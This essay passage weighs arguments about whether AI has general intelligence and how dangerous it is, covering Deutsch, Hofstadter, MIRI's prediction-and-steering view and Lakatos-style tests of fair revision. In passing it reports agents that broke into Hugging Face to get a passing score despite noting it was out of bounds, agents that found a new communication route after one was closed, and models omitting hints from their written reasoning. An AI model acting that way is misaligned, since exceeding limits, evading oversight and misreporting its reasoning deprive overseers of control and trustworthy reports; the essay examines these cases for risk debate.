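Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects. Deutsch can reply that, in his theory, anything able to create explanations in one field can in principle do so in every field. People who don't accept that theory have no reason to treat a single discovery, however great, as proof of general ability.

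A language model's account of how it reached a solution is harder to check than the solution, because the model can give fluent reasons whether or not they were its actual reasons. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. People also misreport why they did things, but somebody would still have to compare the model's account with records of what it did.

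Those records exist for some of the mathematics of 2026. In the unit distance case, Shankar got a fair idea of how the model had reached the solution from its written working. But the model did not meet the last condition, because people at OpenAI had chosen the problem. A record showing that a model had posed some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts would come closer to what Deutsch asks for, though a new theorem is not a new theory of physics.

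The test is nearly useless as a reason not to worry. Passing it would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing it shows very little, because almost every human would fail it too. An AI could be far more dangerous than a person long before it solved the hardest problem in physics.

The emphasis on motivation also weakens his earlier reassurance about the paper-clip scenario, that a mind stuck with a single aim would deal badly with the unexpected. A system that can't choose its own motivations is stuck with whatever aim its training gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never reassessed their aim of getting a passing score, yet they were good at getting round obstacles.

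Other followers of Popper reject forecasts of catastrophe because they think the growth of knowledge can't be predicted. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of the podcast *Increments*, argued this in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks such a catastrophe is likely. Popper reasoned that to predict a discovery in detail, one would already have to have made it. Chugg and Masrani therefore see little meaning in assigning a probability to AI doom. This is a reasonable objection to precise figures, but the same premise rules out a confident forecast that nobody will soon discover how to build a dangerous machine.

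### Hofstadter's change of mind

Some sceptics abandoned the objection, most notably Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In that 1979 book, he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said that he had been wrong to think chess required thought, and that a machine could bypass thinking much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

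Hofstadter at first treated language models in the same way. In 2022 he and a colleague asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. He concluded that the model had no idea how little it knew.

A year later, in an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. He found the experience traumatic. His theory of the mind centers on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself. He had never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he said this showed how naive he had been.

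He may have conceded too much on that point. Signals travel one way while a model computes a token, but the software then feeds the token back in, so a loop runs through the text. A defender of his theory could argue that language models confirm it. He still criticized some of what the models wrote. In The Atlantic that July, he complained that when GPT-4 imitated his voice to explain why he had written his book, the text sounded nothing like him and got the reasons wrong.

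One man's change of mind doesn't show that the machines understand, and his fear was greater than GPT-4's abilities warranted. His reasons carry more weight than his alarm, because his theory implied that such networks couldn't do certain things, and he admitted that he had seen them do those things. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to deep learning, made a similar admission in May 2023. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least thirty to fifty years away, and no longer did.

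### How the other side restated its case

People who argue that AI is dangerous have also changed their terms. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe intelligence as prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Neither requires experience or an inner life, so a reader who agrees with Searle can still follow the argument.

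The idea is older than the wording. MIRI's 2015 reply to Searle and Brooks had relied on planning and scientific induction, which are much the same two abilities. In 2008 Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure steering. If a system could have ended up in any of N equally likely outcomes, and only n of those are at least as good by its own preferences as the one it reached, its steering power in bits is

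log₂(N / n).

A system that reaches the single best outcome out of 1,024 scores 10 bits.

It is hard to know what a system prefers. An observer who decides that a stone prefers to lie exactly where it is will credit it with enormous steering power. To avoid this, the observer has to name the preferred outcome first, then change the circumstances and see whether the system still reaches it. A kicked stone doesn't come back, but when OpenAI closed the route its agents had been using to communicate, the agents found another. People can therefore test for steering, but showing that a machine steers well doesn't establish where it will steer, and the book's frightening conclusion needs a separate argument about that.

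Yudkowsky and Soares have also been accused of changing their argument after the fact. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge fairly well which outcomes people would approve of. MIRI's earlier writings had treated human values as extremely hard to specify, and he thought its researchers should admit that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected. They replied that they had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it act accordingly.

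They had drawn this distinction by 2013, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote an essay titled *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. The July attack also supports the distinction, since many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then carried on. But the reply doesn't fully address Barnett's point, which was that developers could now use a model's judgement to help specify what they want, not that MIRI had predicted ignorant machines. If a risk argument listed two obstacles, stating human values and getting a machine to follow them, the first should now be considered smaller than before.

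Other writers claim that machines have already reached the human level. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued that language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, every human ability, or a mind that works like ours. *Language and Thought* (2025) makes a more limited claim, that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains. By its standard, a system needs only to make reasonably good inferences about many kinds of subject, without relying on memory alone.

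Calling such a system "human-level" could mislead readers. The month after the *Nature* comment appeared, every frontier model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Chen and his colleagues could answer that a general intelligence may have gaps, but then readers can't infer much from "human-level" about what the system can do in a new situation. They also can't infer much about how dangerous it is, because the AI risk argument concerns systems more capable than people, and a machine can outdo people at breaking into computers without matching them at everything.

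In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest dropping the single scale, arguing that no one number can sum up general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know which abilities tend to go together. They think AI is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with elementary mistakes, sometimes within one subject. A system may therefore have general intelligence despite making silly mistakes, and a brilliant result on one task doesn't show that its ability extends to others.

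This describes the record since 2023 better than either "parrot" or "human-level" does. Its defenders could use it to excuse every failure as strangeness. They can avoid that by specifying which goals and environments they mean, since a system that failed across most of them wouldn't be generally intelligent by their own definition.

With a strange intelligence, neither a foolish answer nor a sensible one is a safe guide to what it will do in the next case. This matters for AI risk because both sides have taken reassurance from such answers, much as people often judge how far to trust someone from a few samples of their work.

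### When a revision is fair

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought it normal for scientists to protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it. He called such a change progressive if it led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if it only explained away what had already happened. Four questions apply the same thought to this dispute:

1. Has the person acknowledged that the earlier claim failed?
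2. Did they have a reason for the new claim before the result that made them need it?
3. Could anyone observe something that would count against the new claim?
4. If the claim about what machines lack has become narrower, has the conclusion about danger become narrower too?

The 2023 paper *Language models and psychological sciences* criticises sceptics for repeatedly moving the boundary they said language models would never cross, first from the Winograd schema to cause and effect, then to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. The designers hoped that only common sense would reveal the right answer, but models learned to answer well anyway. Still, replacing a test that machines have passed isn't unfair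 in itself.

The complaint is fair to critics who quietly moved on after machines passed their tests, but not to Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and the others who announced in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that their own test had been beaten. They denied that machines now had common sense, and accepted that the test had been a poor measure of it. A critic can honestly make that concession once or twice, but after several such defeats it becomes more likely that the machines have at least part of the ability.

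Brooks does well on the first question. He has not changed the wording or dates of his 2018 predictions, and as each one's year passes he colours it to mark it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He also has a category, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like something he said would take much longer but that depend on people behind the scenes. He could use it to avoid admitting that a prediction was wrong, so it matters that outsiders can check whether people were involved. For example, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for human confirmation that some blocked junctions. The same check can be applied to the unit distance proof, and Gowers says that nobody intervened between the question and the answer.

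Bringsjord does worst on the first question, since he says that none of his predictions has failed. Some of his claims do well on the third, because reasoning about the infinite and about beliefs about beliefs is easy to test. He does better on the fourth than his reputation suggests, because he has gone from arguing that superintelligence is impossible to warning about machines that can't reason validly.

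Deutsch passes the second and third but has difficulty with the fourth. Trained programs have now solved unfamiliar games, found new proofs and got past barriers people set for them, and the ability he says they lack has shrunk to choosing their own problems and creating deep new theories. Anyone who still concludes from his work that such programs pose no new kind of danger needs an argument that the danger depends on what they still can't do.

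Yudkowsky and Soares do well on the second question, because prediction and steering were in MIRI's argument long before ChatGPT. They do much less well on the third. They compare their forecast to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is easy to predict even though the path of each molecule isn't. They are confident that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but they don't claim to know when anyone will build it. Years without a catastrophe therefore wouldn't count against them until such a machine existed, and if they are right, it would kill everyone before anyone could use the evidence.

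Weaker systems can still provide some evidence. People who treat the July attack as a sign of what more capable systems will do should also give some weight to the sharp fall in break-ins that OpenAI found when it tested its models under product conditions. They should say how large and lasting a fall would make them less afraid.
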